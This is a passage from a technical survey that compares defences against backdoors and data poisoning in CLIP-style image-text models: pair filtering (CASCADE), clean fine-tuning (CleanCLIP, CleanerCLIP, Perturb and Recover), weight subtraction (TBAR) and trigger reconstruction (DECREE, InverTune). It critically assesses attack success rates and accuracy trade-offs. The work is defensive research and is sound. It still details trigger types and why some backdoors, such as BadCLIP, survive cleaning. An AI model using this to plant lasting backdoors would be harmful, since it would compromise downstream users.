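The middle part is the transport cost between each image and its caption. It gives the most weight to the patches and words that fit best, which limits the harm from a caption that is only partly right. The last part applies the same kind of cost within each image and within each caption, and is included only in the matching epochs.

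A small trigger occupies only a few patches, so most of the material still has to go to words about the rest of the scene. That may be why matching by parts resists a patch attack, but it can't be the full explanation, because OTCCLIP also stops triggers that cover the whole picture. These are the attack success rates on one million pairs, in per cent:

| Attack | Undefended | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | OTCCLIP |
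|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 93.3 | 11.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Label-consistent | 71.0 | 5.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Blended | 99.3 | 23.7 | 5.5 | 0.3 |
| WaNet | 97.4 | 26.3 | 3.4 | 0 |
| Targeted poisoning | 93.8 | 56.3 | 6.3 | 0 |

The poison rate in these tests is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues give 0.5% for the million-pair dataset, but also state a rate of 0.05% for targeted poisoning on all datasets. SafeCLIP's good results would be surprising at 0.5%, because the SafeCLIP paper reports that the warm-up stopped working at that rate.

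#### Accuracy on the same million pairs

Zhang and colleagues took the accuracy scores for the undefended model, RoCLIP and SafeCLIP from the RoCLIP paper and the early version of the SafeCLIP paper. Those experiments used lower poison rates and, for RoCLIP, matching in every third epoch. If Zhang and colleagues ran RoCLIP's attack tests with matching in every second epoch, as they did for their own method, RoCLIP's accuracy and attack results come from two quite different models.

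With that warning, these are the changes from the undefended model, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Zero-shot, RoCLIP | Zero-shot, SafeCLIP | Zero-shot, OTCCLIP | Probe, RoCLIP | Probe, SafeCLIP | Probe, OTCCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | −4.5 | +5.8 | +10.5 | +1.8 | +4.0 | +14.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | −4.8 | +4.8 | +7.0 | +8.5 | +1.4 | +8.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | +2.2 | +3.1 | +8.1 | +12.0 | +1.5 | +12.7 |
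| ImageNet | −3.0 | +0.3 | +0.9 | +1.9 | +2.3 | +3.2 |
| Food-101 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.5 | +9.2 | +0.7 | +11.4 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.8 | +4.2 | +2.8 | +4.6 |
| DTD | −0.1 | −0.6 | +0.8 | +7.0 | +7.8 | +8.8 |
| Stanford Cars | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 | +7.5 | +2.5 | +7.7 |
| FGVC Aircraft | +0.3 | −0.3 | +0.2 | +7.7 | +2.7 | +8.0 |
| Flowers-102 | −0.2 | −0.4 | +0.2 | −0.3 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
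| Average | −1.1 | +1.4 | +2.8 | +5.9 | +2.6 | +8.0 |

OTCCLIP has the highest average on both tests, with 56.7% for the probe. Zhang and colleagues write that it improves both scores on all ten datasets, but zero-shot accuracy fell slightly on food and cars. (On cars, as on aircraft and flowers, every model is close to chance.)

The probe gains of OTCCLIP and RoCLIP are very similar except on Caltech-101, which accounts for over 60% of OTCCLIP's average lead. Augmentation explains RoCLIP's gains, so much of OTCCLIP's may also come from something other than its optimal-transport matching. When Zhang and colleagues replaced this matching with comparisons of whole images and whole captions, probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 79.2% to 75.0%, still well above the undefended model's 70.5%. The matching therefore accounts for about half of OTCCLIP's gain on CIFAR-10. The rest could come from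 the other losses or from training for 32 epochs instead of 24.

### CASCADE: discarding pairs before training

CASCADE, the method in *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (August 2026), judges pairs using encoders already trained on other data, which avoids the problem of judging them with a half-trained model. It goes through the dataset in two stages.

The first stage tests whether a caption fits its image as well as a machine-made one would. A small network taken from an image-captioning system turns the image's vector into the vector of a suitable caption. The score is $|a - b|$, where $a$ is the similarity between the image and this generated vector, and $b$ is the similarity between the image and its actual caption. A dog photo might have $a$ = 0.8. Its own caption might give $b$ = 0.7 and a score of 0.1, while a banana caption might give $b$ = 0.2 and a score of 0.6.

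CASCADE fits a mixture of three Gaussian curves to the scores. It treats pairs as clean if they belong to the lowest curve with a probability above 0.8, and uses the 100 highest-scoring pairs as a reference set of presumed poisoned pairs. The remaining pairs go to the second stage.

The second stage looks only at the text. Poisoned captions all mention the same target, so their vectors lie close together. For each undecided caption, CASCADE computes its average distance $\alpha$ from the reference captions (one minus the average cosine), and does the same for each reference caption against the other 99. With $q$ = 100 reference captions, it then computes

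$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : \alpha_i \ge \alpha\}}{1 + q}$$

This is a conformal p-value, which measures how unusual a caption would be if it were poisoned. A caption further away than all 100 references gets 1/101, or about 0.01. One closer than 40 of them gets 41/101, or about 0.41. CASCADE keeps a pair if $p$ is at most a limit $\varepsilon$ and discards it otherwise. If the references are like a random sample of the poisoned pairs, a poisoned pair that reaches this stage is kept with probability at most $\varepsilon$.

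That guarantee has three weaknesses. The references are the worst-fitting pairs rather than a random sample, and up to 8% of them were clean in the experiments. The guarantee also doesn't cover pairs that the first stage accepts. Finally, if 0.5% of 3 million pairs were poisoned, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 would let 750 of them through. Carlini and Terzis needed only 300 poisoned pairs for an attack that worked half the time.

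In practice, CASCADE did much better. The experiments tested nine attacks on Conceptual Captions, with 0.5% of the pairs poisoned. To catch every poisoned pair, the detector had to discard between 3.2% (Blended) and 15.4% (BadCLIP) of the clean pairs. The average attack success rate was 0.12% for models trained on the pairs CASCADE kept, compared with 80.4% without a defence. Attacks adapted to the detector succeeded 8.5% to 11.0% of the time.

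Two of the published results need checking. BadCLIP worked on 89.3% of images after training on only the pairs accepted by the first stage, and on 0.26% after the second stage was added. But the second stage of the published algorithm only adds pairs to the clean set, so the poisoned pairs accepted by the first stage should remain. Dilution by the added pairs might explain some of the improvement, although Carlini and Terzis found that adding clean data didn't weaken their attack. In a comparison of encoders, the clean accuracy of ViT-B/16 is exactly 4.00 points above that of ViT-B/32 for five of the seven attacks, which is very unlikely if the two encoders were measured separately.

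This test also differs from those of the other three defences. The models started from pre-trained encoders and trained for ten more epochs at a very low learning rate, so clean accuracy on ImageNet is about 58% instead of 10% or 20%. The higher accuracy makes drops easier to see, but the test doesn't show whether the filter would protect a model trained from scratch, which learns much more from the pairs the filter misses.

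On ImageNet, CASCADE's average accuracy over the nine attacks was 58.2%, against 59.7% for training on clean data. Zero-shot accuracy on six other datasets fell further, as these figures in per cent show:

| Dataset | Original CLIP | CASCADE | Change | RoCLIP | CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.6 | 64.8 | −10.8 | 59.0 | 51.4 |
| Stanford Cars | 62.3 | 55.8 | −6.5 | 50.3 | 52.1 |
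| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 86.2 | 80.1 | −6.1 | 72.3 | 77.6 |
| Food-101 | 81.0 | 75.6 | −5.4 | 64.1 | 65.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.6 | 38.0 | −3.6 | 35.8 | 23.1 |
| Caltech-101 | 85.1 | 82.1 | −3.0 | 79.3 | 80.3 |
| Average | 72.0 | 66.1 | −5.9 | 60.1 | 58.3 |

Accuracy does not improve on any dataset, and there are no linear-probe results to show whether the image features got worse. The losses on cars, pets and Caltech-101 may also be exaggerated, because the experiments mainly use a ResNet-50, but the baseline scores for these three datasets appear to be those that Radford and colleagues published for the larger ResNet-101.

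Even with the right baseline, the table couldn't show how much accuracy the filter itself removed, because the original CLIP had no further training on Conceptual Captions. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* reports results for a model trained on clean pairs when tested on ImageNet, but not on these six datasets. Those missing results would have shown how much accuracy the extra training alone removes.

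## Fine-tuning a backdoored model on clean image-text pairs

Someone who has downloaded a CLIP-style model can try to remove any backdoor by training the model further on image-text pairs they believe to be clean. This often fails with the ordinary contrastive loss, because the clean pairs contain no triggered images and nothing in the loss penalises the link between trigger and target label. CleanCLIP, its later variant CleanerCLIP, and Perturb and Recover each add a loss term meant to break this link without knowledge of the trigger.

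### CleanCLIP

CleanCLIP adds a single-encoder loss (usually called self-supervised, because it needs no labels), which compares each image with a distorted copy of itself and each caption with an altered copy. If $\tilde{x}_j$ and $\tilde{t}_j$ are the copies of image $x_j$ and caption $t_j$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{single}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\langle f(x_j),\,f(\tilde{x}_j)\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\langle f(x_j),\,f(\tilde{x}_k)\rangle/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{\langle g(t_j),\,g(\tilde{t}_j)\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\langle g(t_j),\,g(\tilde{t}_k)\rangle/\tau}}\right]$$

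The left fraction is the probability of picking an image's own copy out of all the distorted images in the batch, and the right fraction is the same for captions. Neither compares an image with text. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CleanCLIP}} = \lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{single}}$$

with both weights normally set to 1. The distorted images come from AutoAugment, a collection of strong changes to colour and geometry, and the altered captions from EDA, which swaps, deletes, inserts and replaces words.

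Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored ResNet-50 models, trained from scratch on 3 million pairs, with each part of the loss alone and with both. Each cell gives zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet and then the attack success rate, in per cent:

| Fine-tuning loss | BadNet | Blended | WaNet | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 19.1 / 99.9 | 18.3 / 99.5 | 18.8 / 99.2 | 19.3 / 83.6 |
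| Contrastive only | 18.5 / 99.8 | 17.8 / 99.0 | 17.9 / 98.0 | 18.4 / 70.1 |
| Single-encoder only | 13.1 / 0.9 | 11.1 / 0.5 | 12.8 / 0.02 | 13.4 / 0.9 |
| Both (CleanCLIP) | 18.1 / 10.5 | 18.1 / 9.8 | 18.7 / 0.1 | 19.0 / 11.1 |

Fine-tuning with the contrastive loss alone preserves both accuracy and the backdoor. The single-encoder loss alone removes nearly all of the backdoor, but accuracy falls by about a third, probably because nothing keeps images and captions aligned. Combining the two losses preserves most of the accuracy, but the trigger still works on about a tenth of images for three of the four attacks. The contrastive loss probably preserves some of the backdoor along with the legitimate links between images and text.

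It is less obvious why the single-encoder loss works, since it isn't computed on triggered images either. Bansal and colleagues argue that the backdoor is a link between an image pattern and a piece of text, so training each encoder independently weakens it. A more specific reason may be that the encoder has to rely on the whole scene to recognise a photograph after heavy distortion, so a single pattern has less influence on the vector. Consistent with this, CleanCLIP reduced the average squared distance between a photograph and its triggered copy from 1.62 to 0.57 in the model with the Blended backdoor, close to the 0.4 of a model without a backdoor.

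#### The public 400-million-pair model

A model with 19% accuracy is of little practical use, so Bansal and colleagues also tried CleanCLIP on their backdoored version of OpenAI's ResNet-50, which was originally trained on 400 million pairs. They used 250,000 clean pairs and a tenth of the usual learning rate. The attack success rate fell from 94.6% but was still 17%, and accuracy fell only slightly, from 58.4% to 57%. They don't report fine-tuning this model with the contrastive loss alone, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the single-encoder loss.

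Two other teams have since run CleanCLIP on the same checkpoint with a BadNet backdoor. Singh and colleagues reduced the attack success rate to 14.5%, with accuracy falling from 57.5% to 53.0%. Xun, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *CleanerCLIP*, reduced it to 1.9%, with accuracy falling from 59.3% to 52.6%. The three teams planted their own backdoors and used different training settings, so their results aren't directly comparable. Still, more thorough cleaning went with larger accuracy losses, of 1.4, 4.5 and 6.7 points. Xun and colleagues also seem to have cleaned the model with the same 500,000 pairs they had used to poison it, but without the triggers, which may have made their backdoor easier to remove.

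### CleanerCLIP's altered captions

EDA changes a caption's wording but mostly leaves its meaning alone. CleanerCLIP keeps CleanCLIP's loss and adds captions whose meaning is deliberately wrong. In each epoch it picks a small number of captions and makes two short versions of each:

- The factual version keeps the main subject, verb and object. "A brown dog is chasing a red ball in the park" might become "brown dog chasing red ball".
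- The counterfactual version replaces the adjectives, the verb or the nouns with random words, giving something like "brown dog chasing red piano".

An extra contrastive term pulls the image towards the factual version and pushes it away from the counterfactual one. The defender doesn't know which target word the attacker chose, so the replacements come from lists of 3,000 words each, compiled with ChatGPT and the dictionary database WordNet.

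Xun and colleagues compared this with plain contrastive fine-tuning and with CleanCLIP, using the same clean data and learning rate for all three. These are the attack success rates on ImageNet, in per cent. SIG is a faint wave pattern over the whole picture, and SSBA is a nearly invisible pattern that differs from image to image.

| Attack | Undefended | Plain fine-tuning | CleanCLIP | CleanerCLIP |
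|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 91.3 | 62.1 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Blended | 68.7 | 40.5 | 13.3 | 12.8 |
| SIG | 80.1 | 7.7 | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| WaNet | 91.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| SSBA | 50.1 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| BadCLIP | 99.3 | 96.2 | 69.9 | 17.9 |

Against SIG, WaNet and SSBA, plain fine-tuning did about as well as CleanCLIP. The single-encoder loss made a large difference only against the two noise triggers and BadCLIP. The altered captions mattered most against BadCLIP, where they lowered the attack success rate by 52 points and accuracy from 52.6% to 51.3%. For the other attacks, accuracy was within 0.2 points of CleanCLIP's.

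The real advantage over CleanCLIP may be smaller than 52 points, because Singh and colleagues' better-tuned CleanCLIP did much better than 69.9% against BadCLIP, though on a different poisoned model. Xun and colleagues also altered 3,000 captions per epoch for BadCLIP instead of the usual 1,000, which a real defender wouldn't know to do. This is a minor problem, because a defender could always alter 3,000, and going from 50 altered captions to 3,000 lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points.

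Some of the backdoor also remains in lower-ranked predictions. After CleanerCLIP, "banana" ranks first for 12.8% of images with the Blended trigger, but it is in the top ten for 46.7%. These lower-ranked predictions would affect a search engine that returns a page of results, though they hardly affect a classifier that returns one label.

### Perturb and Recover

Singh and colleagues doubt that the single-encoder loss removes backdoors. On a ResNet-50 with their striped patch, they gave this loss up to 1,000 times the weight of the contrastive loss. Accuracy fell, but the attack success rate stayed roughly constant, whereas a higher learning rate had reduced it sharply. They concluded that CleanCLIP cleans a model only by moving it far from its poisoned state, in no particular direction.

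This claim is too general. Bansal and colleagues and Xun and colleagues each tested plain fine-tuning and CleanCLIP at the same learning rate, and the two methods gave very different results against BadNet. Bansal and colleagues also found that raising $\lambda_2$ from 0.5 to 8 steadily weakened the Blended attack with little effect on accuracy. But those triggers are noise, which resembles CleanCLIP's own distortions, and for the striped patch the evidence supports Singh and colleagues.

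Their defence moves the model away from its poisoned state on purpose and then restores its accuracy. Let $f_0$ and $g_0$ be frozen copies of the backdoored model's encoders. For a batch of $N$ clean pairs, the average distance that the image vectors have moved is

$$S_f = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\lVert f(x_j)-f_0(x_j)\rVert^2 = 2-\frac{2}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\cos\big(f(x_j),f_0(x_j)\big)$$

and $S_g$ is the same for the captions. With a threshold $\theta$, the loss is

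$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PAR}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\mathbb{1}[S_f\le\theta]\,S_f + \mathbb{1}[S_g\le\theta]\,S_g\Big)$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Because the loss subtracts the distances, it falls as the vectors move away from their old positions. Once they pass the threshold, only the contrastive loss is left, and it brings matching images and captions back together. If the vectors drift back below the threshold, the perturbation term switches on again. In the training curves, the contrastive loss first rises and then falls, while the attack success rate drops.

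Singh and colleagues set $\theta$ to 2.15, which corresponds to an average cosine of −0.075 between an image's old and new vectors. This moves the vectors further than the trigger does in Bansal and colleagues' poisoned model (1.62 on the same scale). The model can stay accurate because image and caption vectors move together, but the user would have to rebuild any search index or linear classifier built on the old vectors.

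The loss doesn't guarantee that the backdoor disappears. Both encoders could apply the same rotation, slightly more than 90 degrees, to all their vectors. That would satisfy the threshold and leave every image-caption similarity unchanged, including the one between a triggered dog photo and "banana". In experiments, training usually reaches a better solution than this.

#### What else contributes

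Perturb and Recover's results also depend on its learning-rate schedule, which starts high and falls quickly, and on mild augmentation with random noise and small blanked-out patches. With CleanCLIP's schedule instead, accuracy was 1.6 points higher, but the striped overlay worked on 25.4% of images rather than 0.1%, and the striped patch on 51.5% rather than 42.4%. After CleanCLIP, both triggers worked on about 62% of images, so Perturb and Recover still does better with CleanCLIP's schedule, but by a smaller margin.

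In a test of the augmentations on the striped overlay, the attack success rate was 18.7% with blanked-out patches alone, 0.2% with noise alone, and 0.1% with both. Random noise evidently accounts for much of the method's effect on this trigger, and the method is also much better at removing a noise patch than a striped one, although Singh and colleagues describe it as free of bias towards particular triggers.

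The experiments lack a control run with the same schedule and augmentations but without the perturbation term, which would show whether the term has an effect. There is indirect evidence that it has some. On ViT-B/32, raising the threshold from 2.15 to 2.3 lowered the striped patch's success rate from 50.1% to 40.6%, and accuracy from 54.4% to 52.3%.

#### Results on four encoders and two tasks

Singh and colleagues tested classification on ImageNet and retrieval on 5,000 photographs from COCO, a dataset with several human-written captions per image. Retrieval is correct if the five captions most similar to a photograph include one of its own, and an attack succeeds if those five include the target. The encoders include one from SigLIP, a relative of CLIP whose training loss is computed separately for each image-caption combination. The table shows results for the text overlay, the word "Watermarked".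 Losses are in percentage points relative to the backdoored model, and attack success rates are in per cent.

| Encoder | Defence | ImageNet accuracy lost | ImageNet attack success | COCO retrieval lost | COCO attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CleanCLIP | 3.6 | 42.4 | 3.0 | 32.5 |
| | Perturb and Recover | 3.5 | 18.1 | 1.9 | 11.4 |
| ViT-B/32 | CleanCLIP | 4.6 | 62.9 | 1.2 | 55.4 |
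| | Perturb and Recover | 3.2 | 37.3 | 1.6 | 45.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | CleanCLIP | 4.8 | 83.4 | 1.2 | 65.1 |
| | Perturb and Recover | 8.5 | 17.0 | 3.9 | 10.2 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | CleanCLIP | 6.3 | 87.6 | 5.2 | 90.1 |
| | Perturb and Recover | 5.4 | 30.9 | 12.4 | 60.4 |

Perturb and Recover has a lower attack success rate than CleanCLIP in every comparison. Its loss of accuracy is similar or smaller on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, but nearly twice as large on ViT-L/14. A more aggressive CleanCLIP run on ViT-L/14, with a similar loss of accuracy, might have narrowed the gap in attack success rate.

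On SigLIP, Perturb and Recover loses slightly less ImageNet accuracy than CleanCLIP but more than twice as much retrieval performance, so the ImageNet results alone would be misleading. The threshold may be responsible. Singh and colleagues raised it to 3.4 for SigLIP without a search, and this value forces the average cosine between old and new vectors down to −0.7.

Retrieval can also reveal a backdoor that classification mostly misses. After Perturb and Recover, the triangle trigger on ViT-B/32 worked on 15.9% of ImageNet images but on 91.5% of COCO photographs. Part of the difference arises because retrieval counts any top-five result as a success, while classification counts only first place. But a triggered photograph's own caption came first only 2.1% of the time, compared with 43.4% without the trigger. Some of that drop could come from the triangles obscuring the picture, and comparison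 with a clean reference model would have shown how much.

Perturb and Recover also works on at least one model that acquired its backdoor in pre-training. Singh and colleagues trained a model from scratch on a million image-text pairs, some with the Blended trigger. The defence reduced the attack success rate from 91.3% to 0.0%, and accuracy rose from 5.9% to 6.1%. Because accuracy was so low to begin with, the test is of little use for judging how much the defence might reduce it.

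### Backdoors that survive CleanCLIP

CleanCLIP's original results come from models pre-trained with the contrastive loss alone. Many later training methods add single-encoder losses to raise accuracy. In *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective*, Verma, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) tested whether CleanCLIP still works on models trained with these added losses.

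They trained ResNet-50 models from scratch on 3 million and 6 million pairs, 0.05% of them with the BadNet trigger. Half the models used the contrastive loss and half used the contrastive and single-encoder losses together. In every model, the trigger worked on more than 99% of images. Verma and colleagues then ran CleanCLIP on 100,000 clean pairs for 20 epochs, with up to 14 learning rates, and measured the model after every epoch. A model counted as clean if its attack success rate was at most 5%. The last column shows the highest ImageNet accuracy, in per cent, of any model that met this condition:

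| Pre-training pairs | Pre-training loss | Accuracy before | Accuracy after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | Contrastive | 16.0 | 16.5 |
| 3 million | Both | 17.0 | 14.2 |
| 6 million | Contrastive | 23.8 | 24.0 |
| 6 million | Both | 23.9 | 13.1 |

The contrastive models lost no accuracy when the backdoor was removed. The accuracy of the models trained with both losses fell by 17% and 45% in relative terms, so a defender could not have preserved it without also keeping the backdoor. With the label-consistent attack, accuracy rose by a relative 10% for the contrastive model and fell by 16% for the model trained with both losses.

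The procedure favours the defence, so the failures are more convincing than the successes. Verma and colleagues used the true trigger to pick the best result from as many as 280 combinations of learning rate and epoch, which a real defender couldn't do. They also chose models with similar starting accuracy, so a weaker starting point can't explain the difference. The batch sizes differed (256 for the contrastive loss alone and 128 for both losses combined), which might have had some effect.

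A likely explanation is that CleanCLIP has little left to change in these models. Pre-training had already minimised its loss on data that included the triggered images, so the models learned the backdoor in a form compatible with that loss. Like Yang and colleagues, Bansal and colleagues found that pre-training on poisoned data with both losses doesn't prevent models from learning the backdoor. The attack success rate was 90.7% for BadNet, 99.2% for Blended and 88.4% for WaNet, and only the label-consistent attack failed.

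Weakly trained models can therefore make a defence look better than it is. Verma and colleagues also planted backdoors in OpenAI's checkpoint, which kept an accuracy of about 60%. Cleaning it lowered that accuracy by 17% (roughly 10 points) when they had planted the backdoor with the contrastive loss, and by 33% (roughly 20 points) when they had used both losses. The contrastive models trained from scratch had lost no accuracy. To learn what CleanCLIP would do to a current model, a tester needs at least one strong checkpoint and at least one model pre-trained on poisoned data with both losses. Perturb and Recover might do better on models pre-trained with both losses because it doesn't use the single-encoder loss, but Singh and colleagues didn't test it on one.

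### Unknown triggers and optimised ones

These defences are attractive mainly because they need only a small set of clean pairs and don't require the trigger or the poisoned data. Singh and colleagues used 250,000 clean pairs, 1/1,600 of the number used to train OpenAI's models. Fine-tuning removes nearly all of the backdoor for WaNet and most noise triggers, and lowers accuracy by a few points. It works less well against structured triggers such as stripes and text.

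Backdoors with optimised triggers, such as BadCLIP, are even harder to remove. An ordinary backdoor gives triggered images their own cluster, which fine-tuning can break up without affecting anything useful. BadCLIP's triggered images lie among images of real bananas, and clean training data that includes bananas helps preserve that region. On ResNet-50, BadCLIP's success rate was 30.4% after Perturb and Recover, compared with 40.1% after CleanCLIP. On ViT-B/32, the rates were 18.2% and 19.6%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs that Singh and colleagues measured on ResNet-50.

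Kong, Fang and colleagues (2025) judge in *Neural Antidote* that fine-tuning the entire model offers only marginal resistance to the strongest attacks and often lowers clean accuracy, especially when clean data are scarce. "Marginal" understates the best published result against BadCLIP here, a fall in attack success rate from 99% to 18%. But an attacker who can submit several images needs only one to succeed. If each has an independent 18% chance, at least one of five will succeed 63% of the time.

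## Removing only the trigger's effect, or screening inputs

Fine-tuning on clean pairs changes the whole model to remove a single association, so it tends to lower accuracy on images unrelated to the trigger. Some newer defences try to change only the part of the model that responds to the trigger. Others leave the weights unchanged and check incoming images for triggers.

### Subtracting the backdoor from the weights

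TBAR builds on earlier work on fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning on a task changes each weight by some amount, and researchers call the list of these changes a task vector. Adding the vector to the original model gives it the new skill, and subtracting the vector can remove a skill. Abdelraheem and colleagues treat the backdoor as a skill to subtract:

1. Collect some images with the trigger and caption them as the target.
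2. Train the backdoored model, with weights $\theta_b$, on these images for a short time. This reinforces the backdoor and gives new weights $\theta_{b+t}$.
3. Subtract the old weights from the new ones to get the trigger vector $\tau_t$.
4. Subtract a multiple $\alpha$ of the trigger vector from the backdoored weights.

$$\tau_t = \theta_{b+t} - \theta_b, \qquad \theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_b - \alpha\,\tau_t$$

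If step 2 raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.52 and $\alpha$ is 3, that weight ends up at 0.44. The defender chooses $\alpha$ by trying several values on validation images.

The subtraction preserves accuracy only if clean and triggered behaviour occupy separate directions in weight space. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights before poisoning, and let $\tau_c$ be the part of the later change that concerns clean images. Abdelraheem and colleagues' hypothesis is that

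$$f(x;\,\theta_0+\alpha_c\tau_c+\alpha_t\tau_t)=\begin{cases} f(x;\,\theta_0+\alpha_c\tau_c) & \text{if } x \text{ is clean}\\ f(x;\,\theta_0+\alpha_t\tau_t) & \text{if } x \text{ has the trigger}\end{cases}$$

In other words, the trigger vector has no effect on clean images, and the clean vector has none on triggered images.

To test this, they split a backdoored model's total weight change into the scaled trigger vector and the remainder. They then compared the predictions of a model with both parts to those of a model with only the remainder on clean images, and to those of a model with only the trigger vector on triggered images. The predictions rarely differed over a wide range of scalings. For clean images, this mostly repeats the finding that TBAR preserves accuracy. The result for triggered images is more informative because it suggests that the trigger vector alone can give an unpoisoned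 model the backdoor.

Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, found the same thing more directly. They fine-tuned CLIP models with and without a backdoor and took the difference between the two sets of weights. When they added increasing multiples of this difference to the clean model, the attack success rate rose steeply while clean accuracy hardly changed.

A trigger vector computed from one model can also work on another. Abdelraheem and colleagues computed one from an ImageNet model in which a BadNet patch triggered the label "orange", and subtracted it from a SUN397 model in which the same patch triggered "river". The attack success rate fell from 91.2% to 1.0%, so the vector seems to capture the response to the patch more than the link to a particular label.

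The separation isn't complete, however. The same experiment with the Blended trigger lowered accuracy on SUN397 by 12 points. The loss also varies with the type of encoder. When Abdelraheem and colleagues fine-tuned models on single datasets, removing a BadNet backdoor lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points on a vision transformer and by 5 to 10 points on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network.

#### Results on ImageNet

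The main experiments used OpenAI's ViT-B/32 checkpoint, backdoored with image-caption pairs. The table also includes gradient ascent, a simpler method that trains on the same triggered images but increases the loss instead of reducing it. Each cell gives zero-shot accuracy and then the attack success rate, in per cent:

| Attack | Undefended | TBAR, true trigger | Gradient ascent, true trigger | TBAR, reconstructed trigger | Gradient ascent, reconstructed trigger |
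|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 61.7 / 84.5 | 59.3 / 0.4 | 59.9 / 8.0 | 60.3 / 0.3 | 60.4 / 8.3 |
| Blended | 61.4 / 99.7 | 60.5 / 0.1 | 59.9 / 0.01 | 55.6 / 0.9 | 56.9 / 76.4 |
| WaNet | 61.3 / 93.1 | 60.1 / 0.05 | 58.7 / 0.04 | 56.9 / 0.6 | 60.2 / 35.7 |
| SIG | 61.4 / 99.0 | 59.0 / 0.4 | 58.3 / 0.1 | 55.4 / 5.4 | 56.5 / 3.0 |

Given the true trigger, TBAR removed almost all of each backdoor and lowered accuracy by 1 to 2.4 points, compared with about 10 points for fine-tuning on clean pairs. Accuracy on SUN397 and CIFAR-100 also fell by less than two points. TBAR even works on BadCLIP if the defender has the trigger. On ViT-L/14, it reduced the attack success rate from nearly 100% to 0.14% and accuracy from 74.8% to 72.7%.

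With the true trigger, gradient ascent does about as well as TBAR, except on BadNet, but it is harder to control. One or two epochs can match TBAR, but accuracy often drops sharply with further training. TBAR is more stable because it can only move the weights along one fixed line.

Unlike fine-tuning, TBAR with the true trigger is useful only to someone who has already found an attacker's images. Its ImageNet results also benefit because $\alpha$ was chosen using ImageNet images.

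### When the trigger is unknown

For the "reconstructed trigger" columns, Abdelraheem and colleagues used DECREE, a 2023 method for detecting backdoored encoders. DECREE searches for a small pattern that, when pasted onto images, makes the encoder give them all similar vectors. It optimises the pattern and a mask that sets where and how strongly the pattern covers the image, without changing the model's weights.

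The size of the mask shows whether there is a backdoor. In an unpoisoned encoder, only a large pattern can make unrelated pictures look alike, but in a backdoored one, a small pattern may be enough. These are the mask sizes that Abdelraheem and colleagues found, as a percentage of the largest possible mask:

| Encoder | No backdoor | BadNet | Blended | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 14.7 | 2.1 | 4.5 | 9.2 |
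| ViT-L/14 | 30.1 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 4.4 |

They describe the backdoored models' masks as an order of magnitude smaller than the clean ones, which is true of BadNet on ViT-L/14 but not of WaNet on ViT-B/32, where the mask is nearly two-thirds the size of the clean one. A defender without a clean encoder of the same type for comparison could easily miss the WaNet backdoor.

The defender next has to find the target label, usually by pasting the pattern onto images and seeing which ImageNet class the model predicts. With SIG, the model predicted "television", but an unpoisoned model given the same pattern did too. It took comparing the two models' class scores to find that "banana" had gained the most. The defender can then build triggered image-caption pairs and run TBAR on them.

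A reconstructed trigger isn't identical to the true one, so the defender keeps increasing $\alpha$ for about ten steps after the reconstruction stops working. For Blended and SIG, the final accuracies (55.6% and 55.4%) are just above the search's 90% limit, which is about 55.2% for both. A stricter limit would have preserved more accuracy but might have left more of the backdoor.

DECREE's failure to detect BadCLIP is a serious gap, because fine-tuning on clean data doesn't reliably remove that backdoor either.

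#### InverTune: finding the label first

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InverTune*, work in the opposite order, identifying the target label before reconstructing the trigger. They start with a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern optimised to make the model misclassify any picture it is added to. The optimisation has no particular wrong label in mind. In a backdoored model, though, the easiest wrong label to reach is often the attacker's target, so the defender picks the class whose share of predictions rises most:

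$$\hat{y}^* = \arg\max_y\ \big(P_{\text{perturbed}}(y) - P_{\text{clean}}(y)\big)$$

With a BadCLIP backdoor aimed at "mushroom", the number of ImageNet images labelled "mushroom" rose from 6 to 48,623 out of 50,000. The signal was weaker for other attacks. With WaNet, "mushroom" gained 26.4 percentage points and "agaric", a kind of mushroom, gained 26.0.

The second step optimises a mask and pattern that make the model assign this label to images, while changing each image and its vector as little as possible. The reconstructed trigger need not look like the real one. Sun and colleagues' reconstructions worked on 76% to 91% of images, which was enough for the last step.

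That step, called activation tuning, compares the outputs of the model's neurons for images with and without the reconstructed trigger. It selects the layers where the average outputs differ most, and then the most affected group of neurons in those layers. In ResNet-50, only the last of the four stages stood out, but in ViT-B/32 it was the fourth and fifth of twelve blocks. InverTune then trains only the selected neurons, for 200 steps, with the loss

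$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{selected}} \big(a_i(x) - a_i(x_{\text{triggered}})\big)^2 + \beta\,\big(s(x) - s_0(x)\big)^2$$

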